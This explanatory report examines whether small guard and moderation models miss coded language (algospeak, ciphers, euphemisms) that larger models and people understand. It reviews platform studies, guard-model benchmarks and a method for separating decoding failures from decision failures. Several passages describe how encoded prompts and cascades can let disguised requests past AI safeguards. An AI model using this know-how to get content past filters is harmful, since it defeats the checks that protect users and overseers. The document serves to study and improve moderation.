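# Coded language and small moderation models: do filters miss what larger models understand?

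## Coded language, guard models and what a test of comprehension must show

Coded language is wording that hides a meaning its intended readers can recover. On computer networks it goes back at least to the 1980s, when bulletin board users developed leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. One theory is that they wanted to get forbidden topics past the operators' text filters. Algospeak, a term from about 2021, is coded language that users adopt because they believe automated moderation would penalise the plain word. Someone who writes "seggs" for "sex" in a video caption for this reason is using algospeak even if the platform would not have penalised "sex".

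An automated filter may pass a coded message that its human readers, or a larger language model, understand. The filter may have failed to recover the meaning, or it may have recovered the meaning and still labelled the message acceptable. Counting the messages that got through does not show which happened.

### What moderation models do

On a social platform, a moderation model scores each post, chat line or voice clip against the platform's rules. Other software then uses the score to remove the item, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The game platform Roblox scans text as users type it and blocks a violating message before anyone else sees it, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos that users published between April and June 2026, and automated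 systems detected 97.4% of those violations, according to company figures in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That percentage covers only violations that people or software found, so it doesn't show how many the systems missed.

Some platforms are now moving to larger models. Meta wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems can understand changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. It gave results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for code words. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that the systems often fail on nuance, especially outside English. Meta answered that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content. Neither side's evidence covers coded language separately.

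A chatbot's filter is usually a guard model, or guard, which is a classifier that labels prompts or replies safe or unsafe. It is generally smaller than the generator, the language model that answers the user. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. It is a language model that receives a list of hazard categories along with the text, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names any categories the text violates.

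An input guard checks the user's request before the generator answers. An output guard checks the answer, sometimes while the generator is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard that updates the probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word), so that the application can cut the answer off midway. A request in coded language may get an answer in plain words, which would be easier for the output guard to judge than the request was for the input guard.

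### Why guards are small, and which ones are in use

The main reason is volume. Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters process an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 70,000 a second. Its filter for personal information alone handles 370,000 requests a second at peak. Each check takes computing time while the sender waits.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared the accuracy, speed and cost of 33 moderation systems on the same harmful and harmless texts. Some were specialised guards and others were general language models instructed to act as moderators. On chatbot replies, the 8-billion-parameter guard Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful ones and OpenAI's larger general model, GPT-5.2, caught 95.4%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The guard took 0.13 seconds per item and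 GPT-5.2 took 1.12. A thousand checks cost 95 cents with GPT-5.2 and about one cent with the guard when it processed many texts at once. At Roblox's volume, those prices would mean roughly $5.8 million a day for GPT-5.2 and $67,000 for the guard. Chat lines are much shorter than chatbot replies, so the true sums would be lower, but the ratio would still matter to a platform. Size is only part of the explanation, since Waibl and colleagues found that cost depends more on how an operator serves a model than on whether the model is a specialised guard.

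This result also weakens the suspicion that small guards are simply bad, since the best of them match much larger models on undisguised text. Any weaknesses they have should show up on other kinds of text.

Delay is another reason to use smaller models. *RealGuard* (2026) timed Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, at 29 milliseconds per check and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 at 62. *Exstill* (2026) reported 19.3 and 92.4 milliseconds for the 22- and 86-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks only for attempts to subvert a chatbot. The 86-million-parameter model presumably looks slower than one about a hundred times its size because the two papers used different set-ups. All of these timings assume a graphics processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) noted that guards of 1 to 9 billion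 parameters need on the order of a second on an ordinary processor.

The table lists guards whose developers have published the weights. Most of them appear in Lenin and colleagues' November 2026 comparison. The other sizes come from *TRACE* (2026), *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) and Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

| Guard | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
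| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | 22 million, 86 million |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion |
| HaloGuard 1.0 and 2.0 | Astroware | 0.8 and 4 billion; 0.8 billion |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1 and 8 billion |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 and 27 billion |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | Nvidia | 4 billion |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion |
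| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21 billion (3.6 billion active at a time), 117 billion |

Companies' in-house filters can also be smaller than most of these guards. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the voice classifier the company runs at 10,000 requests a second has 320 million parameters.

Developers know that the smallest models handle difficult cases less well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) assigns its 0.8-billion-parameter version to every request and reserves the 4-billion-parameter version for settings that tolerate more delay, because the smaller one has more difficulty with ambiguous and adversarially framed prompts. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, which generates written reasoning before its verdict, for nuanced domains that smaller classifiers handle badly and for uses where delay matters less.

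A common compromise is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and a stronger one judges what the first has flagged. Anthropic estimated that using one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the cost of running the system by about 25%. Its later cascade adds about 1%. The first stage of that cascade is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text) to show what information they contain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that the cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on live traffic. This arrangement is weak against coded language because the stronger check never receives a disguised message that the first stage fails to flag.

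### Three ways of recovering a hidden meaning

The surface form of a message is the characters or images sent, as distinct from their meaning. Codes differ in what a reader needs besides the surface form to recover the meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish eleven classes of mechanism. Three broad groups are enough to ask what a small model might lack.

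Reading some codes requires knowing a rule. In leetspeak, "p1zz4" is "pizza", and anyone who knows that digits can replace similar-looking letters can decode words they have never seen spelled that way. Ciphers also follow a rule, but their symbols look less like the letters they replace. Text with invisible characters between the letters is also rule-based. It looks normal on a screen, but the software receives a different string. An encoded prompt is a request to a generator rewritten in a cipher, unusual characters, programming code or another form that the generator must decode.

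Here, a small model could lack the ability to apply the decoding rule. Language models receive text in tokens, and an altered spelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Decoding a cipher also requires working through each letter in turn. A generator can write out the decoded text step by step before it answers, whereas most guard models must classify the text immediately. But this deficit need not be permanent, because an ordinary program can strip invisible characters or reverse a known cipher.

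Other codes depend on a learned convention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some TikTok users wrote "panini" for "pandemic". No rule turns one word into the other, so a reader has to have seen the usage before or guess it from the surrounding words. The same is true of slang, code words and many emoji meanings. A model could lack the meaning of such a term, and a small model presumably retains fewer rare facts than a large one. But size doesn't help when users coined the term after both the guard and the generator finished training, and both then fail on a message that the human reader understands.

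The third group needs inference from context. A parent who asks, in front of a toddler, "Shall we go to the place with the slides?" means the playground and hopes that the child will not notice. Euphemism and circumlocution (talking around a thing instead of naming it) work like this. Every word keeps its usual sense, and the hearer infers the meaning from the situation and shared knowledge. A small model could be worse at this inference. It could also lack the context, because some filters receive only one message at a time. A model of any size would have the same trouble without the rest of the conversation.

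The groups overlap, since a newcomer can work out "seggs" by saying it aloud and a regular user already knows what it means. Firoozfar and colleagues likewise allow a single expression to use several mechanisms.

### What a missed message proves

The comprehension gap is the difference between what the generator or a human reader can recover from a coded message and what the guard can recover. For several reasons, a guard passing a message that people understood does not show that the guard failed to understand it.

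The guard might have passed the plain version of the message too, either because its developer's rules permit the content or because the person who labelled the message harmful was wrong. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on standard tests. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some overlap. The code may also be unreadable to everyone, including the generator, in which case the guard isn't missing anything the generator understands. Or the guard may have understood the message but made the wrong decision.

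Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built their study of guards, *Unread or Unenforced?*, around this last possibility. When a guard passes a harmful message, the error is a decoding failure if the guard never recovered the meaning and a decision failure if it did. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two call for opposite remedies. More training on verdicts can repair a decision failure but not a decoding failure, because a better decision rule doesn't help when the guard hasn't recovered the meaning.

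Tests of guard models usually report the block rate, the share of messages that the guard labels unsafe. Different failures can produce the same block rate on coded messages, so a fair test needs at least four measurements: whether the guard labels the plain version of each message unsafe, whether it labels the coded version unsafe, whether the generator or reader recovers the coded meaning, and how often the guard labels harmless messages in the same code unsafe. The last is the false-positive rate for that code.

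Take an invented case with 100 harmful messages, each in plain words and in code, and 100 harmless messages in the same code.

| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Guard on the harmful messages in plain words | flags 90 |
| Guard on the same messages in code | flags 20 |
| Generator asked to restate the coded messages | restates 85 |
| Guard on harmless messages in the same code | flags 0 |

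The first two lines show a 70-point fall in the block rate, which can be attributed to the code because nothing else about the messages changed. The third line shows that the code is readable. To explain why the guard missed 80 coded messages, the tester also needs to know what the guard itself recovered from them.

Suppose the guard can restate 50 of the coded messages, including all 20 that it flagged. The other 50 are decoding failures. The 30 that it can restate but passed are decision failures. If the 85 messages that the generator can restate include all of the guard's 50, the comprehension gap is 35 messages. Neither model can restate the remaining 15.

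Even this overstates the code's effect. The guard missed 10 messages written in plain words, so up to 10 of the 80 misses might have happened without the code. If all 10 are among the 30 decision failures, the code accounts for only 20 of those failures.

The extra measurement is also hard to get. A guard's fixed format often allows it only to classify, so Zhang and colleagues put the decoding question to the general model the guard was built from. Even a model that can restate a message when asked may not have decoded it while giving a verdict. Some of the 30 decision failures might therefore be decoding failures. A probe that reads the model's activations during the verdict tests for decoding more directly.

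If the guard instead flags 18 of the 100 harmless coded messages rather than none, its 20 flags on the harmful ones no longer look like comprehension, because it flags nearly as many harmless messages. The simplest reading is that it reacts to the look of the code about 18% of the time, whatever the content, and catches perhaps 2 harmful messages in 100 by their meaning. We can also no longer assume that the guard could read every message it flagged. Of the 18 harmful messages flagged for the look of the code, about 9 would be messages the guard can restate and 9 would be messages it cannot. That leaves about 41 decoding failures and 39 decision failures, compared with 50 and 30 in the first reading.

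A high false-positive rate can also hide a gap completely, because a guard that flags most messages, harmful or not, will catch most of the harmful coded ones. Waibl and colleagues measured 95.3% detection and 81.9% false positives for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, on a mixture of prompts with the typical features of attempts to get round safeguards. Only some of these prompts used codes. On harmless prompts of this type, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general language models.

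The plain-text baseline also needs to include harmless prompts. The two guards that Zhang and colleagues studied differed by 22 points in how often they blocked harmless prompts before any encoding, so comparing only their block rates on coded prompts would have wrongly attributed that difference to the code. When encoded prompts include an instruction to decode them, the guard may also react to the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by putting harmless plain text inside the same instruction and counting how often the guards blocked it.

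## What users do on platforms: interviews, video captions and collections of posts

Unlike the platforms themselves, outside researchers usually can't look up what a filter decided about a post, and many see only the posts that stayed up. They have therefore studied coded language mostly by asking users why they alter words or by counting altered words in what people publish.

Estimates of how common the practice is depend on whether one counts users, channels, videos or individual uses of a word. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) found altered words on 80% of the Chinese video channels studied but in only 15% of the videos. Words that at least one creator had altered still appeared in their plain form about 97% of the time.

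### Altered hashtags on Instagram

In an early case, Instagram banned some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, and users who knew about the ban began to spell the tags differently. Chancellor and colleagues studied the altered tags in 2016. They found more talk of self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts in posts with these tags than in the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). Chancellor suggested letting people search for the banned tags and showing them links to help organisations.

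According to the university's headline, the ban made things worse. That may be right, but the users in the worst condition may also have been the most determined to keep posting. In that case, the ban would have separated them from the other users without worsening their condition.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed up with a study of more than two million Instagram posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. They write that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Users might therefore keep using an altered tag even after it stops getting past the filter.

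Respelling presumably worked because the ban applied to exact strings of characters. Matching strings doesn't involve interpreting meaning, so this history shows how people respond to a ban but provides very little evidence about what a language model would miss.

### What TikTok creators believe about the filter

Creators on newer platforms often don't know which words are penalised. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, notes that creators on TikTok, YouTube and Twitch have no public list of these words. They avoid obvious words, such as those for sex and drugs, and then related subjects such as race and mental health, just in case.

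In June and July 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about this guesswork. To find them, the researchers compiled 70 algospeak terms from news articles and social media posts, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" and "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide". They searched TikTok for each term and messaged 198 creators whose videos used one. The 19 who took part made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ life, books and pole dancing. The researchers excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so the interviews don't cover people who use algospeak to hide harmful content.

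The creators said they altered words because TikTok had removed or hidden videos that broke no rules. They complained that the filter ignored context, acted at random, missed real violations and was biased against marginalised groups. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". TikTok had also removed a sex educator's anatomical diagram but left more explicit videos up.

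Most of the 19 creators believed that TikTok searched on-screen text, captions and hashtags for keywords. Many also suspected that it scanned the audio, and one whispered sensitive words for that reason. Creators who showed people in revealing clothes sometimes added the words "fake body", hoping the filter would not count the picture as nudity. This trick works only if the filter considers the caption when judging the image. Some creators also altered spellings, which works only if the filter matches characters without recognizing the intended word.

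All 19 creators reported fewer problems after they started using algospeak, and one estimated that it worked 90% of the time. Many also thought that TikTok's filter gradually learned the codes. They said it had begun to recognize "s3x", so people switched to "seggs", and one creator expected it to recognize that eventually too. Some found that a new word such as "unalive" worked better than a respelled one. This is plausible, since no decoding rule covers a newly coined word.

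But the creators could not know what would have happened to the same video with plain words. One of them had discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed code. Another said that TikTok had suppressed a video on LGBTQ issues ten times before the eleventh attempt reached the recommendation feed. That video used a lot of algospeak, but after so many attempts it is impossible to tell whether the wording or luck got it through.

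Larger surveys have the same difficulty. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. Marginalised users often felt that the platform censored posts that followed its guidelines. The questionnaire gave very few views as a possible sign of suppression because users themselves treat low views as evidence, but videos also get few views when people aren't interested in them.

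The suspicion has some basis, though. Ungless and colleagues cite leaked documents, published by the German site Netzpolitik in 2019, showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people and others. A TikTok spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in 2022 that users' fears were misplaced, since many popular videos discussed subjects related to sex. Both accounts can be true, because a platform may allow a subject in general and still suppress particular people who raise it.

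Altering words has also spread to posts that face no obvious risk. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok creators alter words most often when discussing contested subjects such as race, gender and sex. They attribute the wider spread to TikTok's culture of imitation, in which an altered word can be a joke, a social comment or a sign of political allegiance. mxeddie (2025), in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape*, summarises a later survey of TikTok users' motives, which found that people mostly altered words when they believed the platform moderated the subject, but that some groups, particularly Black users, also did so to be creative with language.

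Some altered words are not algospeak in the strict sense, because the writer wasn't thinking about a filter. A researcher who counts every altered word as attempted evasion will overestimate how common evasion is.

### Altered words in 200,000 film recaps

Zhao measured the practice from the captions of Chinese film-recap videos rather than from people's memories. These videos retell a film's plot over clips from it, and the captions are part of the picture. Creators alter the captions but not the narration. Zhao collected 200,913 of the videos from 96 YouTube channels and extracted the captions with text-recognition software. Seventy-three of the channels also had an account of the same name on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger following.

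The study covers only one kind of alteration, in which letters from Pinyin, the romanised spelling of Chinese, replace some or all of a word's characters. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the creator kept the first character of the word for "elf" (*jing ling*) and replaced the second with an L. Zhao fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 examples to pick out likely alterations and guess the original words. Zhao then checked every entry by hand, kept 2,067 terms, and counted how often each word appeared in altered and in plain form.

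These counts are a lower bound, because they leave out emoji, skipped characters and substitute words. They also can't show how well GPT-4o interprets such captions, since the dictionary contains only terms the model identified.

The table gives the results for nine of the 15 topic groups.

| Topic of the plain word | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
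| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| Superlatives and rankings ("most", "first") | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Crime | 3,241 | 1.51% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.10% |

Across all 15 groups, creators altered about 90,000 of 3.3 million occurrences of the listed words, or 2.7%. Much of this came from the 30% of channels that altered more than a tenth of the listed words they used. If Douyin reliably penalised these words, creators who depend on it would be unlikely to leave so many unaltered.

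The dictionary contains hardly any political names or LGBTQ terms. Zhao assumes that creators avoid those subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe. If so, counts of altered words miss the speech that people most fear to publish.

Zhao argues that creators follow a shared norm about what is risky. In every topic group except ghosts, medicine and luxury, more than three-quarters of the channels altered some terms. Superlatives are the clearest example. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and creators sometimes disguise "first" even when they are only narrating a film.

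To find out what creators might be worried about, Zhao restored the plain words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check scripts before posting. Cizhua most often flagged uncivil and violent language, and Check51 most often flagged possible breaches of the advertising law. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample, and creators had left most of the flagged words unaltered, so they didn't simply follow these two tools in choosing which words to alter.

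Zhao found 498 videos, from 26 channels, in which the creator read out a sponsor's message in the middle of a recap. In a regression that accounted for each channel's usual rate, the share of listed words that creators altered was 1.26 percentage points lower in these videos than in those without an advertisement. Zhao had expected the share to be higher, because the creators had more money to lose.

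The pattern differed by topic. In videos with advertisements, creators altered fewer words about police (1.3% against 3.3%) and about poison and drugs (2.6% against 5.4%) than in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day. They altered more superlatives (3.0% against 2.2%) and more words about blood (3.4% against 2.9%). Zhao suggests that sponsored creators take extra care with wording that Douyin or the advertising law explicitly warns about, but leaves open why they take less care with other topics. The figures for single topics come from only a few hundred videos. Zhao found no significant change in a channel's alteration rate after its first advertisement, so there's little reason to think advertising caused the difference.

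Douyin has told creators that many of these alterations are pointless. One of its vice-presidents said the restrictions on wording apply only to e-commerce, and that it was a rumour that people must write *mi* ("rice") for "money". The company also says it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. Creators still alter them, and Zhao concludes that they don't trust the platform and that their beliefs about moderation affect what they write more than the moderation itself does.

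The conclusion about behaviour is convincing. The creators may still be right about the filter, since Douyin has its own reasons to play down its restrictions and Zhao had no record of its decisions. If Douyin can read the altered words, these captions don't show a comprehension gap, however many stay up.

The YouTube captions also can't show which platform a creator was worried about, because creators who make one version of a video for several platforms tend to write for the strictest. An altered word that stays up on YouTube may never have needed altering there.

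### Harmful posts and unwelcome subjects

The creators in the interviews mostly wanted to discuss ordinary subjects, but other people use the same methods to spread content that a platform has good reason to remove. The eating disorder communities are one example. Another is anti-vaccination groups on Facebook, which renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" so the company would not flag them for misinformation.

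In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied "toxic algospeak", coded language that conveys harm while evading detection. From 721,236 climate discussions on Reddit, they selected the 13,780 posts (1.9%) that scored at least 0.60 on their evasion measure, TES. Such a score can rank posts by how evasive they seem, but it can't measure how often posts escape moderation unless someone checks it against what moderators and filters did. A lower cut-off would also have produced a larger share than 1.9%.

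Agarwal and Falade report agreement figures for harm but not for evasion. A language model rated how harmful the posts were, and its ratings agreed fairly well with the experts' consensus (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

Some posts in the study used euphemistic labels that readers in general could recognise, while others misused scientific jargon in ways that only readers with expertise in the subject saw through. The estimated harm was 16.5% lower for those expert readers. A small model that missed the jargon posts would be missing what most human readers also miss. Any measured comprehension gap therefore depends on which human readers the researcher uses as the standard.

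People can also misread a code that doesn't involve specialist knowledge. Some TikTok users wrote "mascara" when discussing sexual partners and sexual abuse. The actress Julia Fox took one such post literally, replied in a way that seemed unsympathetic, and later apologised.

mxeddie objects to these substitutes for a different reason. Survivors who are looking for support can't easily find posts that say "grape" for "rape", and people who want to avoid the subject can't easily hide them. The codes also reinforce the taboo and risk making sexual violence sound trivial. mxeddie accepts that platforms may suppress the plain words, and would like them to work out better rules with advocacy groups.

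Users also write in code about contested political subjects. After the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, some TikTok creators wrote "shmortions" for "abortions". Supporters of the Palestinians have used the watermelon emoji in place of the flag. *SPECIMEN #2025-K*, a conference poster from 2026, gives "cute winter boots" as a code for political resistance. Calhoun told Yates, of the University of Illinois News Bureau, that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects already marginalised people, and the contested subject is often these people's own lives.

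A coded word is a poor label for harm because harmful and harmless posts can use the same words. "Unalive" might appear in a threat, a suicide awareness video or a post about a friend's death. A filter that decodes "seggs" as "sex" and then allows a lesson on condoms has made the right decision, but a test that requires every coded post to be blocked would record a miss. The interviewed creators said TikTok sometimes learned a code word and then restricted harmless videos that contained it, because the filter recognized the word's meaning but not what the video was about.

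### Whether an altered word changes the outcome

Audits should be able to show whether altered wording gets past filters, since a tester can post or search for the same thing in plain and altered words and compare the results. The main recent audits have a broader scope. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), testers used their own accounts to check 47 Instagram safety features in two rounds, the first in March 2025 and the second in June and July. They gave 30 of the features the worst rating. One was Hidden Words, which is supposed to filter offensive words out of teenagers' comments and message requests. Fairplay describes it as largely ineffective.

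A feature could get that rating because it no longer existed or because a tester bypassed it in under three minutes, so the rating doesn't show whether changing the spelling made any difference. Fairplay also cautions that its tests can't show how often people exploit these weaknesses.

Some of the failures involved plain words, so the filter's ability to detect altered ones wasn't the main problem. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) describes how the Tech Transparency Project set up a test account for an imaginary 15-year-old and searched Instagram for "fight". Instagram recommended the hashtag #fight, which led to videos of street fights and of children punching each other.

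In other tests, the platforms themselves suggested searches. Teen accounts on Instagram could view content promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and autocomplete recommended search terms to them, according to Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts Fail to Protect Children, Safety Tools Testing Reveals*. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council judged 51 of 86 child safety features on four platforms to be broken, buried or missing. After a teen account searched for eating disorder content on TikTok, the platform suggested a search for ways to hide that one wasn't eating. The suggestion described the behaviour in ordinary words without naming the disorder, so a filter that looked only for the name would have missed it.

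Search results offer a little direct evidence that a platform recognises some codes. Meta has told the US Senate that it tries to hide results for searches related to suicide or self-harm and to direct people to help instead, according to *Facebook's Search Interventions*. TikTok did something similar with a few coded terms in 2022. When the three interviewers searched TikTok for their 70 terms, three of the terms returned no videos and brought up a reminder of the rules or a crisis line. One was "sewer slide", which sounds like "suicide". TikTok had evidently connected the phrase with its meaning, perhaps only by adding it to a list. This doesn't show whether TikTok would also have removed or hidden a video with that phrase in its caption.

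A post's reach is harder to study than search. The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024) describes an investigation into complaints that Instagram was hiding posts in support of the Palestinians. The journalists examined hundreds of screenshots and videos and the metadata of thousands of accounts and posts, and interviewed 20 users who believed that Instagram had blocked or demoted their content. The users had no shared definition of shadowbanning. They reported vanished comments, broken links and falling view counts, all of which could also have innocent causes.

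In a better test, researchers would post the same video many times from comparable accounts, half the time with a caption in plain words and half the time with one in altered words. The repetition is necessary because two identical videos can reach very different numbers of people. The test would also need both harmful and harmless videos, for the reasons given in the previous section. Posting harmful videos on a live platform raises ethical problems, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

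Even this would show only what the platform did. A tester still couldn't tell whether the system misunderstood the coded language or understood it and made the wrong decision. A human moderator may also have made the final decision, and moderators miss things too. Fairplay reports that in half of the most severe bullying cases, the content looked harmless or even positive to a reviewer who didn't know the context.

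## Tests of models on real slang, euphemism and coded posts

When a post stays up on a platform, an outsider can't tell whether the filter misread it. Researchers who give similar text directly to a model can see its answer. They may ask whether a post contains coded language, what the coded words mean, or whether the post breaks a rule. Studies often merge these three tasks, although a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

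A woman complains in a caption that she lost her account because she is an "accountant", a common TikTok code for a sex worker. A model could flag the word as unusual without identifying its meaning. It could also define the code correctly when asked, but interpret the caption literally when not prompted about it. Or it could correctly allow the caption even though it misinterpreted "accountant" as her actual job. Most studies cover only one of these tasks, but the graded experiment in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tests models on both recovering meaning and detecting violations.

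### Noticing that a post is coded

To test detection, Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in English between October 2025 and May 2026. Some contained a term from a broad list of likely codes, and the rest were a random sample. Two annotators independently decided whether each post was coded and marked the exact words. They agreed closely (kappa 0.85), and after they discussed their disagreements, 44.8% of the posts counted as coded.

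The researchers then gave the posts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, always with the same four worked examples. They compared a prompt with no taxonomy, one that described their new taxonomy of eleven classes of mechanism, and prompts based on four older taxonomies. They also trained two small classifiers, one on word counts and the other on short runs of characters. In the table, the first figure for each large model is without a taxonomy and the second is with the new one.

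| Model | Accuracy, English posts | Coded English posts found | Accuracy, Chinese reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5%, 84.3% | 60.3%, 77.2% | 58.3%, 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2%, 83.2% | 71.9%, 80.2% | 71.9%, 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8%, 82.8% | 66.9%, 73.4% | 54.9%, 62.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 68.1% | 63.4% | not tested |
| Character-based classifier | 68.4% | 51.4% | not tested |

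All three large models missed many coded posts. GPT-5.4 missed about 40% with the plain prompt and 23% with the taxonomy. With the plain prompt, it found slightly fewer coded posts than the word-count classifier, but it was more accurate because it labelled 7% of the ordinary posts as coded, compared with 28% for the classifier.

Neither small classifier is a good stand-in for a modern guard, partly because a guard's job isn't to spot codes. The classifiers also learned only from the posts in their training data. Firoozfar and colleagues put all posts with the same keyword in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier trained on posts collected with "seggs" was never tested on others collected with that word. This is a sensible way to imitate newly coined codes, but a program that counts words has little information to use when the word is new. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, is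 built on a language model whose training text may have included "seggs" many times before it was trained as a guard.

The large models also had to identify the coded words. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 62.3% of the expressions that the annotators had marked (its span recall), up from 48.3% without it. A partial overlap could count as a match. Its precision, the share of its own marks that were right, fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. The taxonomy made the model more likely to call something coded. Firoozfar and colleagues think this could suit early screening, but they warn against removing posts on this basis.

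With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found nearly all the posts whose codes follow a rule: 95.2% of those with ciphers and similar systems, up from 58.7%, and 94.0% of those with altered spellings, up from 79.5%. It did less well on ordinary words with a conventional second meaning (71.1%, up from 56.2%) and on euphemism and circumlocution (76.3%, up from 65.2%). This may be because a prompt can explain a rule in a sentence but can't list every convention. However, GPT-5.4 also found all 29 posts with alternative names for particular people, companies or products, up from 62.1%, even though those names follow no rule. Some of these figures come from few posts (only 63 for the ciphers), and the annotators sorted the codes into the same classes that the prompt described, which may make the new taxonomy look more effective than it is. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with two of the older taxonomies than with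 none.

The Chinese reviews in the last column come from the dataset in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). Chinese-speaking customers of American businesses sometimes hide complaints in Google Maps reviews that look positive or neutral. For example, a reviewer writes the Chinese words for "newspaper" and "eat" because they sound like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek V4 was barely more accurate than calling every review ordinary, which would have been right 51% of the time. GPT-5.4 marked only 12% of the coded expressions.

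This may reflect the prompt more than the models. In their own test, Wan and colleagues used a prompt that defined coded language and gave examples of the kinds found in these reviews. With that prompt, an earlier DeepSeek model found 79% of the coded reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%. Two models about the size of many guard models did worse. Qwen2.5-7B found 43%. Llama 3.1 8B, the general model behind Llama Guard 3, found 68%, but only about a third of the reviews it flagged were coded.

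Coded reviews are also rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones (0.35%), so they had to search a much larger collection to assemble their 900 examples. If Gemini made errors at the same rates on ordinary reviews, then out of 10,000 it would flag about 32 that were coded and roughly 600 that were not.

Large models can also label too many phrases as euphemisms. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, asked whether a phrase was a euphemism in a particular sentence. For example, "disabled" is a euphemism when it describes a veteran but not when it describes a firewall. GPT-4o called 77% of one set of Turkish examples euphemistic when 59% were. This tendency would have raised its score on a test made up entirely of euphemisms.

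Biyik and colleagues also trained a smaller multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on English euphemisms that have a Turkish counterpart. It reached an F1 score of 0.85 on those English terms and about 0.7 on Turkish ones. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The English score may be too high because the same term could appear in both training and test sentences.

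### Restating the meaning

In an early test, Fillies and Paschke (*Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to decode the algospeak terms from the 2022 interviews with TikTok creators. It correctly decoded 79.4% of them, including all 17 respellings but only 13 of 21 emoji. When they added an example sentence for each term it had got wrong, the total rose to 98.5%.

Those conditions made the task easier than real filtering. Each prompt described the kind of alteration to expect, for instance that "not see" sounded like the intended word ("Nazi"), and the researchers revised the prompts until they worked for more than half of the terms of each kind. A filter gets no such hint and must first detect that something is coded. Fillies and Paschke also point out that GPT-4 may have learned many of the terms from news coverage in 2022.

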